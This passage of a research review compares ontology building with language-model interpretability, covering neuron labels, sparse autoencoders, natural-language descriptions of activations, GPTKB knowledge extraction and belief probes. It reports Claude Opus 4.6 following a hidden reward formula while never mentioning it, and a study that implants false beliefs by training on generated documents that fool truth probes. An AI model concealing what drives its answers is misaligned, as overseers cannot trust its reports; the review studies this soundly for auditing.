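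| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold. Goodfire's test left one part of its model untouched, and counting that part raises the share kept from about 8% to 18%. An auditor who wanted to check every neuron behind one word might therefore have to read hundreds of thousands of labels, though these results don't show that individual neurons are hard to understand.

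Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that earlier researchers paid too much attention to what activates a neuron and too little to what it adds to the output. In this research, done in an Anthropic fellowship programme, they describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for both a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in the output. An automatic description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John.

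By this measure, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The John neuron passes because the measure treats the word as the concept. A knowledge base would give the tool and the evangelist separate identifiers, and an auditor checking the model's facts would also need to tell them apart.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. This partly supports both sides. Each neuron is readable, so the fact isn't split into meaningless pieces. But no single neuron contains it, and a learned feature might still summarise what many neurons do together.

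Neurons are part of the model, so researchers who study them don't have to train a second network or worry about what its reconstruction leaves out. But neurons aren't the best unit for every job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoder features had in Google DeepMind's test. Neurons were about as good as trained methods at changing a model's behaviour. The case for superposition as the main reason neurons looked unreadable is much weaker than it was in 2022, but the best direction for detecting something like harmful intent may still involve many neurons.

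### Descriptions in sentences

Some newer methods produce words directly, so nobody has to label a dictionary first. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each earlier number changes each later one. Researchers average many of these tables to get one per layer, then use it to convert activations into scores for words. Shone and Dunlap used the lens to read what neurons add. Some positions in a text make the average noisy, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, compute a table for each group and mostly discard the groups that give poor results.

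A list of words still leaves out how the concepts are related. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the autoencoder's dictionary with ordinary prose. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The reconstructions capture about 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

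This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

The researchers could also change the model's behaviour by editing a description. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at a single point. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Since neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a possible answer,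 the edit can't have worked just by making the new word more likely. It seems to have changed how the model represented a relation, which a feature labelled "reward" could not show.

However, the descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements were more reliable when they were about general themes or recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Researchers can read the passage to check claims about its content, but not claims about what the model is thinking.

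Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions mainly to suggest explanations that they can test by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, often before the text gave any plausible reason to think so. The researchers then suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers. They searched the training data and found such examples.

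## Which problems of ontology building return in interpretability

Ontology builders have to choose categories, name them, decide when two entries stand for the same thing, and judge how much they have left out. Researchers who describe a trained network face the same tasks, except that the network already works before they describe it. Few of them mention ontologies, so the comparisons of categories, identity, coverage and evaluation in this section are inferences from results they published for other reasons. But researchers have themselves compared the role of names in networks and in logical models, and some have proposed using ontologies to interpret networks.

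### Choosing the categories

Cyc contained several models of time because Lenat's team had stopped looking for a single general theory of time, space or causality. They instead wrote microtheories that together covered the common cases. Judging by Lenat's example of occupations, poorly chosen categories mainly made a knowledge base longer, and the extra assertions could still be true.

Some interpretability researchers hoped to settle such questions by studying a trained network, because a large enough sparse autoencoder might recover the categories the network itself uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this hope. A list of features is "canonical" in the paper's sense if it is unique and complete, and no feature on it breaks down into smaller ones.

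"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. It tests what the larger dictionaries add by inserting their features into smaller ones. A feature that improved the reconstruction had added something new, while one that made it worse mostly repeated what was already there. The 768-feature dictionary was incomplete, since 657 features in the 1,536-feature dictionary had no close match in it, including one for the phrase "make sure".

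Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which is that they can include a separate feature for each combination of concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape, but two must be active for a blue square. With nine features, one for each combination, only one must be active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine features, although they contain no new information. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would favour 100 features over 20.

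Leask and colleagues tested whether real features were combinations of this kind by training another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It described each feature with about four simpler ones on average. The parts of an "Einstein" feature included scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things and words starting with a capital E. The parts of a feature for the Android operating system included Californian cities. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so these lists are far from full definitions.

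Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task. This is close to Lenat's solution of having several theories of time. Leask's team studied only two models and remains unsure whether canonical units exist, so a better method might still find some.

### General features with gaps

When a dictionary grows, a general feature often splits into more specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B that has separate features for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l. This does little harm, since anyone interested in the letter can use both features.

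The researchers also found a more troublesome effect, which they call absorption. One feature appeared to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on the word "short". Instead, a feature for "short" itself was active, and it also carried the information about the first letter. When the researchers switched off the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the first letter. If they first removed the part of that feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, switching it off had little effect.

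The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. An autoencoder can reconstruct s + h in two ways:

| Active features | Strengths | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" and "short" | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| One feature that points halfway between s and h | √2 | about 1.41λ |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second uses fewer active features. Since "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can merge the two directions and leave the general feature inactive on that word without making the reconstruction worse.

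Ontologists also save space by leaving out general categories. A medical record that lists a specific type of pneumonia can leave out "pneumonia" itself, because SNOMED CT's definitions supply it. The autoencoder leaves out the general category too, but has no rule for restoring it. An auditor who searched for every word on which "starts with S" was active would miss "short" without warning. A poor choice of categories in an ontology may only create extra work, whereas the autoencoder's choice leads to wrong answers.

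Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. A simple probe could still recognise many of the words that the features missed, so the network contained the information but the autoencoder's description of it was faulty. They suggest that future work could use absorption to recover hierarchies of features, which would let researchers build the missing rules from the gaps.

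### Labels that claim too much

The label "starts with S" is too broad, because some words that start with S don't activate the feature. The feature scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed words and false alarms. Chanin and colleagues warn that looking at the words that activate it could give "a false sense of understanding", since those words don't include the exceptions.

A label can also fit the examples a researcher has seen but misidentify what the feature detects. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A researcher who looked at the photographs might label the responsible feature "fish" and later find that it didn't respond to a fish in the sea.

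This resembles McDermott's complaint about programs whose names suggested that they did more than their code actually did. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* makes the comparison with neural networks directly, using a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. The essay argues that the diagram looks easier to interpret than it is, because much of its clarity comes from the English labels. In the discussion, one reader agreed that a learned probabilistic model differs from a neural network mostly in degree. Another thought the point important but the title too strong.

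The objection to the title seems right. An engineer who writes the diagram by hand at least intends "rain" to mean rain and can correct the model when it doesn't. Nobody intended a unit in a trained network to mean anything, so the problem of misleading names returns, and the labeller has less to go on.

### When two features count as one

Wikidata gives each thing one central entry, but every newly trained dictionary has its own numbering. The features themselves can also differ, even when the training data is the same. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and in one case, with about 131,000 features, only about 30% were shared.

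Researchers therefore need a rule for matching features. Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. After exploratory analysis, they set the threshold for a match at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2.

Matches of this kind are not transitive. Suppose feature B is 40 degrees from feature A, and feature C is another 40 degrees in the same direction. A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.77, as do B and C, so both pairs match at a threshold of 0.7. But A and C are 80 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.17. An inference engine that treated each match as owl:sameAs would conclude that A and C are identical. Leask and colleagues avoid this by exchanging linked features as a group, without claiming that they all mean the same thing.

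Researchers can't compare directions this way between different models, because the numbers in one model's activations don't correspond to those in another's. They can instead check whether two features are active on the same texts, or train a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can use one dictionary for two models. A shared dictionary is similar to Wikidata's solution, but a shared entry can still hide a difference. For example, a feature for Chancellor Helmut Kohl and a feature for anyone with that name would both be active on political news, but only the second would be active on a review of a book by another Helmut Kohl. Researchers can also miss similarities, and *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) argues that superposition can hide what two networks have in common.

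Wrongly matching features between two networks does less direct damage than a wrong match in a knowledge base, where an inference engine can spread the error to thousands of conclusions. Neither network uses the match, so it doesn't change their behavior. But it can mislead people. For example, an auditor might approve a new model because one of its features looks like one that was harmless in the old model.

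### How much is missing, and whether it matters

Nobody could say what percentage of common sense Cyc contained, because nobody had a list of all common sense. Researchers can detect gaps in a dictionary of a network's features, though, by replacing the network's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and measuring how much worse the network performs. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

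Other measures look more favourable. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, increasing the dictionary 128-fold raised the share of the loss recovered from 91.5% to 98.0%. These higher figures are compatible with the less favourable ones, since the last small improvements in a language model's loss take a great deal of training. An auditor should ask which measure a researcher is using, because "98% recovered" could describe a model that had lost much of what it gained from training.

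Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that much of an autoencoder's reconstruction error can be predicted from the original activations, which suggests that autoencoders consistently miss certain kinds of structure. A dictionary with one feature for every example could remove the error, but it would be no easier to read than the data.

Narrow subjects are easier to cover, as they were for ontologies. When researchers replaced GPT-2's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions, performance fell by 40% if they had trained the autoencoder on general text, but by 10% if they had trained it on text for one task. Like an ontologist, a researcher who picks the training text also decides in advance which distinctions are likely to appear. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while ones trained on chats have one.

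Evaluation by size alone is a weaker parallel than the others. Cyc's progress reports gave the number of assertions, and the number of features in a dictionary is no better as a measure of success. But interpretability researchers have been much quicker than Cycorp to publish tests on actual tasks, including tests their methods failed. In one, a simple probe beat an autoencoder at recognising harmful requests. Sharkey and colleagues also cite a success, in which a single feature classified sentences by whether they were acceptable English, and did so more accurately than the official labels of a standard test set.

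### Advantages that ontologists didn't have

Language models can now draft the labels, so this step no longer takes person-centuries. But at one minute each, checking the labels by hand for the 16 million features in the GPT-4 dictionary would still take about 133 person-years, and a new model would need a new dictionary.

Researchers can also test a label by intervening on the model. For the word "short", Chanin and colleagues could establish which feature carried the information about its first letter and which part of that feature mattered. Deleting an assertion from Cyc tested only the knowledge base, because there was no second system for the assertions to describe. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the intervention test stopped working after layer 17, because the model had already copied the information to another position in the text.

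The most important difference may be that a language model can use a feature nobody has labelled, whereas Cyc could use only facts that had been entered or derived. Interpretability can therefore be useful even when it is incomplete. If researchers understand one safety-relevant feature out of 16 million, they can use that knowledge before they understand the rest.

But this also removes a source of correction. When a wrong assertion in a knowledge base causes a wrong answer, somebody may notice and fix it. A wrong label doesn't cause errors in the network's output, so it can go uncorrected until someone tests it or relies on it.

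### Ontologies as a yardstick

Some researchers use existing ontologies to check what they find in networks. They often use WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words by meaning and places each group under a more general one. For example, "robin" comes under "bird", which comes under "animal".

In 2024 Kiho Park and colleagues used WordNet to test how language models arrange general and specific concepts. They expected the direction for a general concept to be at right angles to whatever a more specific concept adds. For example, if "animal" is (1, 0) and "bird" is (1, 0.8), the difference is (0, 0.8), and its dot product with "animal" is 0. Adding this difference to a representation makes it more bird-like without changing how strongly it represents "animal". They found the predicted pattern in Gemma and Llama 3 for more than 900 WordNet concepts.

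*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) confirms that the hierarchy exists but explains it more simply, as a result of which words occur near each other. A similar arrangement appears in word2vec, an older method that learns from this co-occurrence. The directions with the most variation separate broad categories, and those with less variation separate finer ones. The same pattern also appears in large language models, and it doesn't require concept directions to be at exact right angles.

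Agreement with WordNet suggests that a model has learned how people use words, but it doesn't establish that the model infers that robins breathe from the fact that animals do. To test that, researchers would have to change the "animal" part of the model's representation of "robin" and see whether its answers about breathing changed.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) infers which concepts fall under which others from a model's representations and checks the results against WordNet. It also combines pairs of concepts to find a more general one. For "dog" and "wolf", the results include "predator". This is sensible, but WordNet's closest shared category is "canine", and "predator" also covers sharks. A model can organise animals by what they do as well as by ancestry, so a score based on one hierarchy may count a reasonable alternative as a mistake.

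d'Aquin and Klochko (2025), in *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning*, use a knowledge graph to define features as well as score them. Their method takes the 20 inputs on which a unit is most active and the 20 on which it is least active, then looks up each input in the graph. A program builds a short series of questions about the inputs' properties, called a decision tree, to tell the two groups apart. The tree serves as an approximate definition, and its accuracy measures how interpretable the unit is.

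They first tried this on a network that read biographies of painters, with DBpedia as the graph. One unit seemed to respond mainly to socialist realists, and its tree was 92.5% accurate. They then applied the method to a network that predicts a property of materials from their atomic structure. For each layer, the table gives the average accuracy of the 16 best trees, each limited to one question:

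| What the trees described | Average accuracy, lowest to highest layer |
|---|---|
| Single neurons | 74% to 81% |
| Features from sparse autoencoders | 78% to 84% |
| Cells of a self-organising map, which groups similar activations | 78% to 87% |

These scores would be more informative with a random control. If a graph had 200 unrelated yes-or-no properties, each no better than a coin toss, the best one would classify at least 28 of 40 inputs (70%) correctly by chance more than 95% of the time. The autoencoders also had three times as many units as the layers they described, which gave them more chances to produce 16 good ones. The self-organising maps had only 25 cells each, so a larger number of units doesn't explain their lead.

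d'Aquin and Klochko recognise that a low score has two possible causes. The unit may have no clear meaning, or the graph may lack the right concept. They think such failures could be the most valuable results, because they might show where to extend the graph. For an auditor, though, this is a serious limitation. An ontology can confirm that a network has concepts people have already written down, but a low score can't distinguish a meaningless feature from an important new one. The feature for text hidden in base64 would probably have failed such a test.

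### Cyc as the readable side of a network

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, proposed paying Cycorp to release Cyc for interpretability research. In *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, he describes a tool that would automatically match human-readable concepts to the contents of a network. The match might be only loose, with several features for one concept and several concepts for one feature.

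Byrnes argued for using Cyc instead of ordinary English because Cyc had separate terms for the different senses of a word. The English label "friend", for example, might mean a companion or a Quaker. Cyc's millions of assertions could also help check whether parts of a network had been linked to the right terms. If a researcher linked part of a network to Cyc's term for a screen door, the network should be consistent with the assertion that air can pass through one. Conflicts with many such assertions would suggest a bad link.

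Some readers doubted that Cyc was worth the money. One guessed that Cycorp would cost $25 million and argued that researchers could achieve more by spending that money on existing language models, which could already generate knowledge bases. Others pointed out that Cycorp could release Cyc without being bought, and that researchers could estimate Cyc's value from the parts already published. Byrnes welcomed the idea of generating a knowledge base automatically but wondered where its unambiguous labels would come from.

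The proposed check against Cyc tests a language model's knowledge, but it can't show whether the researcher has linked a concept to the right feature. The model can answer correctly that air passes through a screen door even if the researcher has linked the concept to the wrong feature, because the answer may not depend on that feature. Only an intervention can test the link. If changing the supposed screen-door feature left the model's answers about screen doors the same, the match would probably be wrong.

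By January 2026, Byrnes was calling the original proposal badly outdated. He still wanted a large, open and readable model of the world, but he wasn't attached to Cyc and preferred machine learning if it worked better and cost less. He gave the project three stars out of five. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that even an excellent version would go unused or be only slightly more helpful than a mediocre one.

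In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he also warns against relying on interpretability alone, because some learned knowledge may be very hard to describe, such as the habits of a charismatic salesperson, and nobody could carefully examine millions of entries. A brain-like system would also keep learning, so its developers would have to keep pausing it to check what had changed, and a less careful competitor could overtake them. A better knowledge base would give researchers more facts for testing a match, but they would have to repeat the tests as the system learned.

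## Writing out a language model's beliefs as a knowledge base

Byrnes's readers suggested generating a knowledge base from a language model instead of paying for Cyc. The knowledge base would also give auditors a record of the model's beliefs. Materialization, the method behind GPTKB, builds one by prompting the model for facts, so nobody has to find or label features first.

### Filling in the blank

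*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) turned known facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill in the blank. The best model tested, Google's BERT-large, ranked the right word first for 32% of the facts from Wikidata. It scored 75% on relations with one answer in each direction and 24% on those with several. It assigned Rome and Florence about equal probability as the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, a composer from Florence.

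Rewording a sentence could raise or lower the score, so Petroni and colleagues described their results as a lower bound on what the models knew. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) recounts that a more varied set of prompts raised BERT's scores significantly. But a model can also fill in a blank correctly without knowing the fact. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reviews evidence that BERT could guess answers from superficial clues in the wording, and that its accuracy dropped sharply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement. For example, *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) reports that a model could complete "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and "Birds can ___" with "talk" when the word "Talk?" was placed in front.

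Current models are much harder to fool, but fill-in-the-blank tests have another limitation. If researchers take all their questions from Wikidata, they can't discover a belief about something that isn't in Wikidata.

### From Vannevar Bush to 100 million triples

GPTKB avoids this by letting each answer determine the next questions. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, describe the procedure, which they first applied to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

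1. Ask the model for all the facts it knows about one entity, as triples. They started with Vannevar Bush, an engineer who imagined something like hyperlinks in 1945.
2. Ask the model which objects in those triples are names of particular things. MIT is one, but a date isn't.
3. Put the new names in a queue and ask about each of them in turn. Alan Turing is two steps from Bush, and Kyoto is three.
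4. Merge relations and classes whose names mean nearly the same, such as "isA" and "instanceOf".
5. Merge duplicate people. Two entries count as one person if they have the same birth date, similar names and at least 30% of their triples in common.
6. Have the model arrange the classes in a hierarchy.

The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and as few as five or ten for obscure ones. It also tells the model to return an empty list for subjects it doesn't know. Hu and colleagues stopped after ten rounds, with names still in the queue. By then the program had queried the model about 5.8 million names, and the model had returned facts for half of them.

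The team later repeated this with GPT-4.1, a stronger model, as Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *GPTKB v1.5*:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 |
| Time | 27 hours | 18 days |
| Triples judged true | 31% | 75.5% |
| Triples judged plausible | 61% | 5% |
| Triples judged implausible or false | 8% | 19.5% |
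| Subjects also in Wikidata | 37% | 43% |

To estimate accuracy, the researchers took 1,000 triples from each version, searched the web for the subject and object, and had another language model compare each triple with the top five results. They also checked 100 of the GPT-4.1 triples by hand and found 75% correct and 14% wrong. The rest were undecidable, mostly because part of the triple made no sense. The GPT-4.1 version had a higher share of false triples, but GPT-4.1 doesn't necessarily make more mistakes, because most of GPT-4o-mini's triples were only plausible, with search results that neither confirmed nor refuted them.

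The overlap with Wikidata also depends on the method. In a separate sample from the GPT-4o-mini version, only 24% of subjects had an exact match in Wikidata, and another 6.5% had a match with a similar name. A subject that isn't in Wikidata may be real but obscure, or the model may have invented it, as GPT-4o-mini probably did with "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI". *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) found that entities further from Bush were less likely to be in Wikidata, but that the triples about them were roughly as accurate as those about closer entities.

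An auditor, though, wants to find what the model gets wrong, and a false triple can be a faithful record of that, so accuracy is the wrong measure of success for an audit. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples they couldn't verify and found that 32 had the wrong object. One of these gave William McKinley, the US president who died in 1901, as the current representative of an Ohio congressional district. Another nine had a dubious relation, probably because the program had merged relations that meant different things. An auditor can learn something about GPT-4.1 from the McKinley mistake, but only about the program from a merging mistake.

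### The missing husbands and wives

Marriage is symmetric, so a consistent knowledge base that contains (Marie Curie, spouse, Pierre Curie) should also contain (Pierre Curie, spouse, Marie Curie). Hu and colleagues found that only 8,000 of the 318,000 spouse triples in the GPT-4o-mini version, or 2.5%, had a matching triple in the other direction. In the GPT-4.1 version, 16% did.

This may look as if the models contradicted themselves about most marriages. But a missing triple isn't a denial, and it can have several causes. Suppose that the triple about Pierre is missing:

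| Possible cause | Does the model contradict itself? |
|---|---|
| The program stopped before asking about Pierre | No |
| The model listed other facts about him | No |
| The model used another name for Marie, and the program didn't merge the two | No |
| The model can't recall his wife when asked about him | No, but its knowledge works in only one direction |
| The model named a different wife | Yes, unless he married twice |

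There may also be nothing to match, because the model invented the first marriage.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether spouse triples were missing because the program had asked too few questions. They took 100 triples that named B as A's spouse but had no matching triple for B, and asked GPT-4.1 who B's spouse was. It gave the expected name in 9% of cases, no name in 13%, and a different name in the other 78%. The different names are better evidence of inconsistency than the missing triples were, since the model gives B as A's spouse but someone else as B's. However, some of the original triples were probably false, and in those cases the expected name was wrong too.

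The test doesn't establish Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric. A model could encode the rule that marriage goes both ways and still fail to recall an obscure person's spouse. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this problem the reversal curse, where a model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn "B is A". Researchers could test for the rule itself by putting the first triple in the prompt and then asking who B is married to.

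An ontologist could add the 310,000 missing triples with one rule stating that "spouse" is symmetric. This would make GPTKB more useful as a reference work but less useful for an audit, because it would hide which triples the model failed to produce.

### Asking again

Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 runs it returned about 21 triples each, and in another 32 it returned about 38 each. Together, the 52 shorter answers contained 79 different triples. Any two of these answers shared about two thirds of their triples, but the average triple appeared in only 14 of the 52. The model therefore repeated a core of facts nearly every time and added others that rarely came up again, some of which were only rewordings.

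Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeated the whole procedure on topics small enough to finish. They ran it ten times each on ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 stock index, using GPT-4.1-mini with its randomness setting at zero. They measured the overlap between two runs as

$$\frac{\text{entities in both runs}}{\text{entities in either run}}$$

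For Babylon, the average was 0.33. If two runs each find 1,670 entities, as was typical, they share about 835, or half of each list (835 / 2,505 = 0.33). When names with nearly the same meaning also counted as matches, the share of entities with a match rose to 58%. Well-known entities were more likely to reappear, while the "Celestial Bull" had entries in only two of the ten runs.

Keeping only the entities found in three runs gave more stable results. When Giordano and Razniewski compared such lists, 75% of the entities had a match, but each list contained only about 560 to 690 entities. An auditor who did this would get a more reliable record but miss more of what the model can recall.

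The language of the prompt mattered much more than the starting point. The Turkish run found 412 entities about Babylon, while the Russian run found about 6,000. The researchers stopped the Italian run after four days, when it had reached nearly 12,000 and was still producing slight variations on the same names. Only 22% of entities had a match in another language, or 28% after translation into English. Imperfect translation and matching explain some of this low overlap, but an auditor who prompted only in English could still miss a good deal.

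### When an answer is a belief

*Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) defines a belief as any proposition that a model considers true, whether or not it is actually true. This definition separates belief from accuracy but provides no way to tell what a model considers true. An answer that appears in only two runs out of ten is weak evidence of a belief.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) doubts that a bare language model has beliefs, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and tracking the truth helped them do it. Tracking the truth might similarly help a model predict text.

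Whether a model does this is then an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for answering it. They apply these criteria to the model's internal representations because they think its behaviour is too limited as evidence. For example, a researcher can't encourage honest answers by paying the model for accurate forecasts.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a failure |
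|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on matters the model should know | "Paris is in France" counts as false |
| Coherence | It fits with rewordings, negations and combinations | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both count as true |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it the same way for different subjects | The method works for cities but not for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Changing it makes no difference to the answers |

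Each criterion is a matter of degree, but they still exclude some methods that once looked promising, including early truth probes, which separate true statements from false ones. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on sentences without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

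The probes had evidently learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. This is hard to avoid because researchers have to train a probe on settled facts, most of which are also widely accepted and easy to check online. The probe may detect either of those properties instead of truth. It could then go wrong on disputed claims, which are the ones an auditor most wants to ask about.

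Interventions can help test whether the model uses what a probe has found. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Researchers could shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and ask again. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, the representation was probably functioning as a belief.

More recent research suggests that behaviour is better evidence than Herrmann and Levinstein expected, at least for strong models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models cases with an unknown yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then tried to explain all 16 answers with one number, z, the model's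 degree of belief. For decisions, they assumed that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where α and β are specific to each question, and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weak models did much worse. Among the best models, simply asking for a probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

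This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn a model's beliefs by asking, but the questions were about cases described in the prompt, whereas GPTKB records facts that a model recalls from training. The beliefs also changed as the models reasoned. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times and asked for a probability several times after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the preceding reasoning. A single entry in a knowledge base can't record a belief that the model forms in one conversation and not in another.

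### Facts that researchers implanted

These tests would be easier to judge on a model whose beliefs researchers had chosen. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Believe It or Not* by implanting 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To implant a fact, they either gave the model a persuasive prompt, edited its weights directly, or trained it on 40,000 generated documents in which the fact was true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

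They then measured how deeply the model held each fact. To see whether it applied the fact elsewhere, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To see whether it would defend the fact, they told it that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or had another model argue with it. They also used truth probes to check whether the model represented the fact as true.

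Direct editing did poorly throughout. The prompted model used the false facts in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged. The model trained on documents usually used the facts and kept to them when challenged, except for the least plausible ones. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. The model had no settled belief about the law by this report's strict definition of belief.

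An ordinary truth probe mostly classified the false facts as true after both prompting and training, so it would have missed the difference between the two. Slocum and colleagues therefore built a harder test, implanting 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and training probes specifically to tell true from false. These probes detected most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones from the training documents. A probe may also succeed for the wrong reason. One seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was, and the generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

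These results should worry an auditor who hopes to catch false beliefs by looking for signs of doubt. A model trained on enough plausible documents can apply and defend a falsehood much as it would a fact, and its answers won't show where the belief came from.

### What a list of triples leaves out

GPTKB would probably never record the false belief about cakes. It queries the model only about named things, such as Vannevar Bush, and its prompt instructs the model to return nothing for any other subject, such as cake. This excludes most of the common sense that Cyc's ontologists spent decades writing down.

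A list of facts also leaves out skills and goals. GPT-4.1 can translate a letter or write a program, but no set of triples about Bush or Babylon contains these abilities. Asking a model about its goals may not reveal them. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always chose the rewarded answer without mentioning the reward.

A model's omissions can also mislead. Ghosh and colleagues report that ChatGPT, when asked whether it knew more men or more women, answered that it probably knew more men. They call this false because GPTKB has 1.16 people labeled female for each one labeled male. But only about 22% of the entries for people give a gender. In the GPT-4o-mini version, "female" was almost twice as common as "male", although male first names outnumbered female ones by 47% to 37%. The models may mention gender more often for women, so ChatGPT's answer could well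 be right.

Small changes in wording can also affect answers. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) found that models checking true statements were 92% accurate when the user began with "I know that" and 86% accurate without such a cue. GPTKB uses one prompt for every subject, which makes its entries easier to compare but doesn't show which answers would change with a different prompt.

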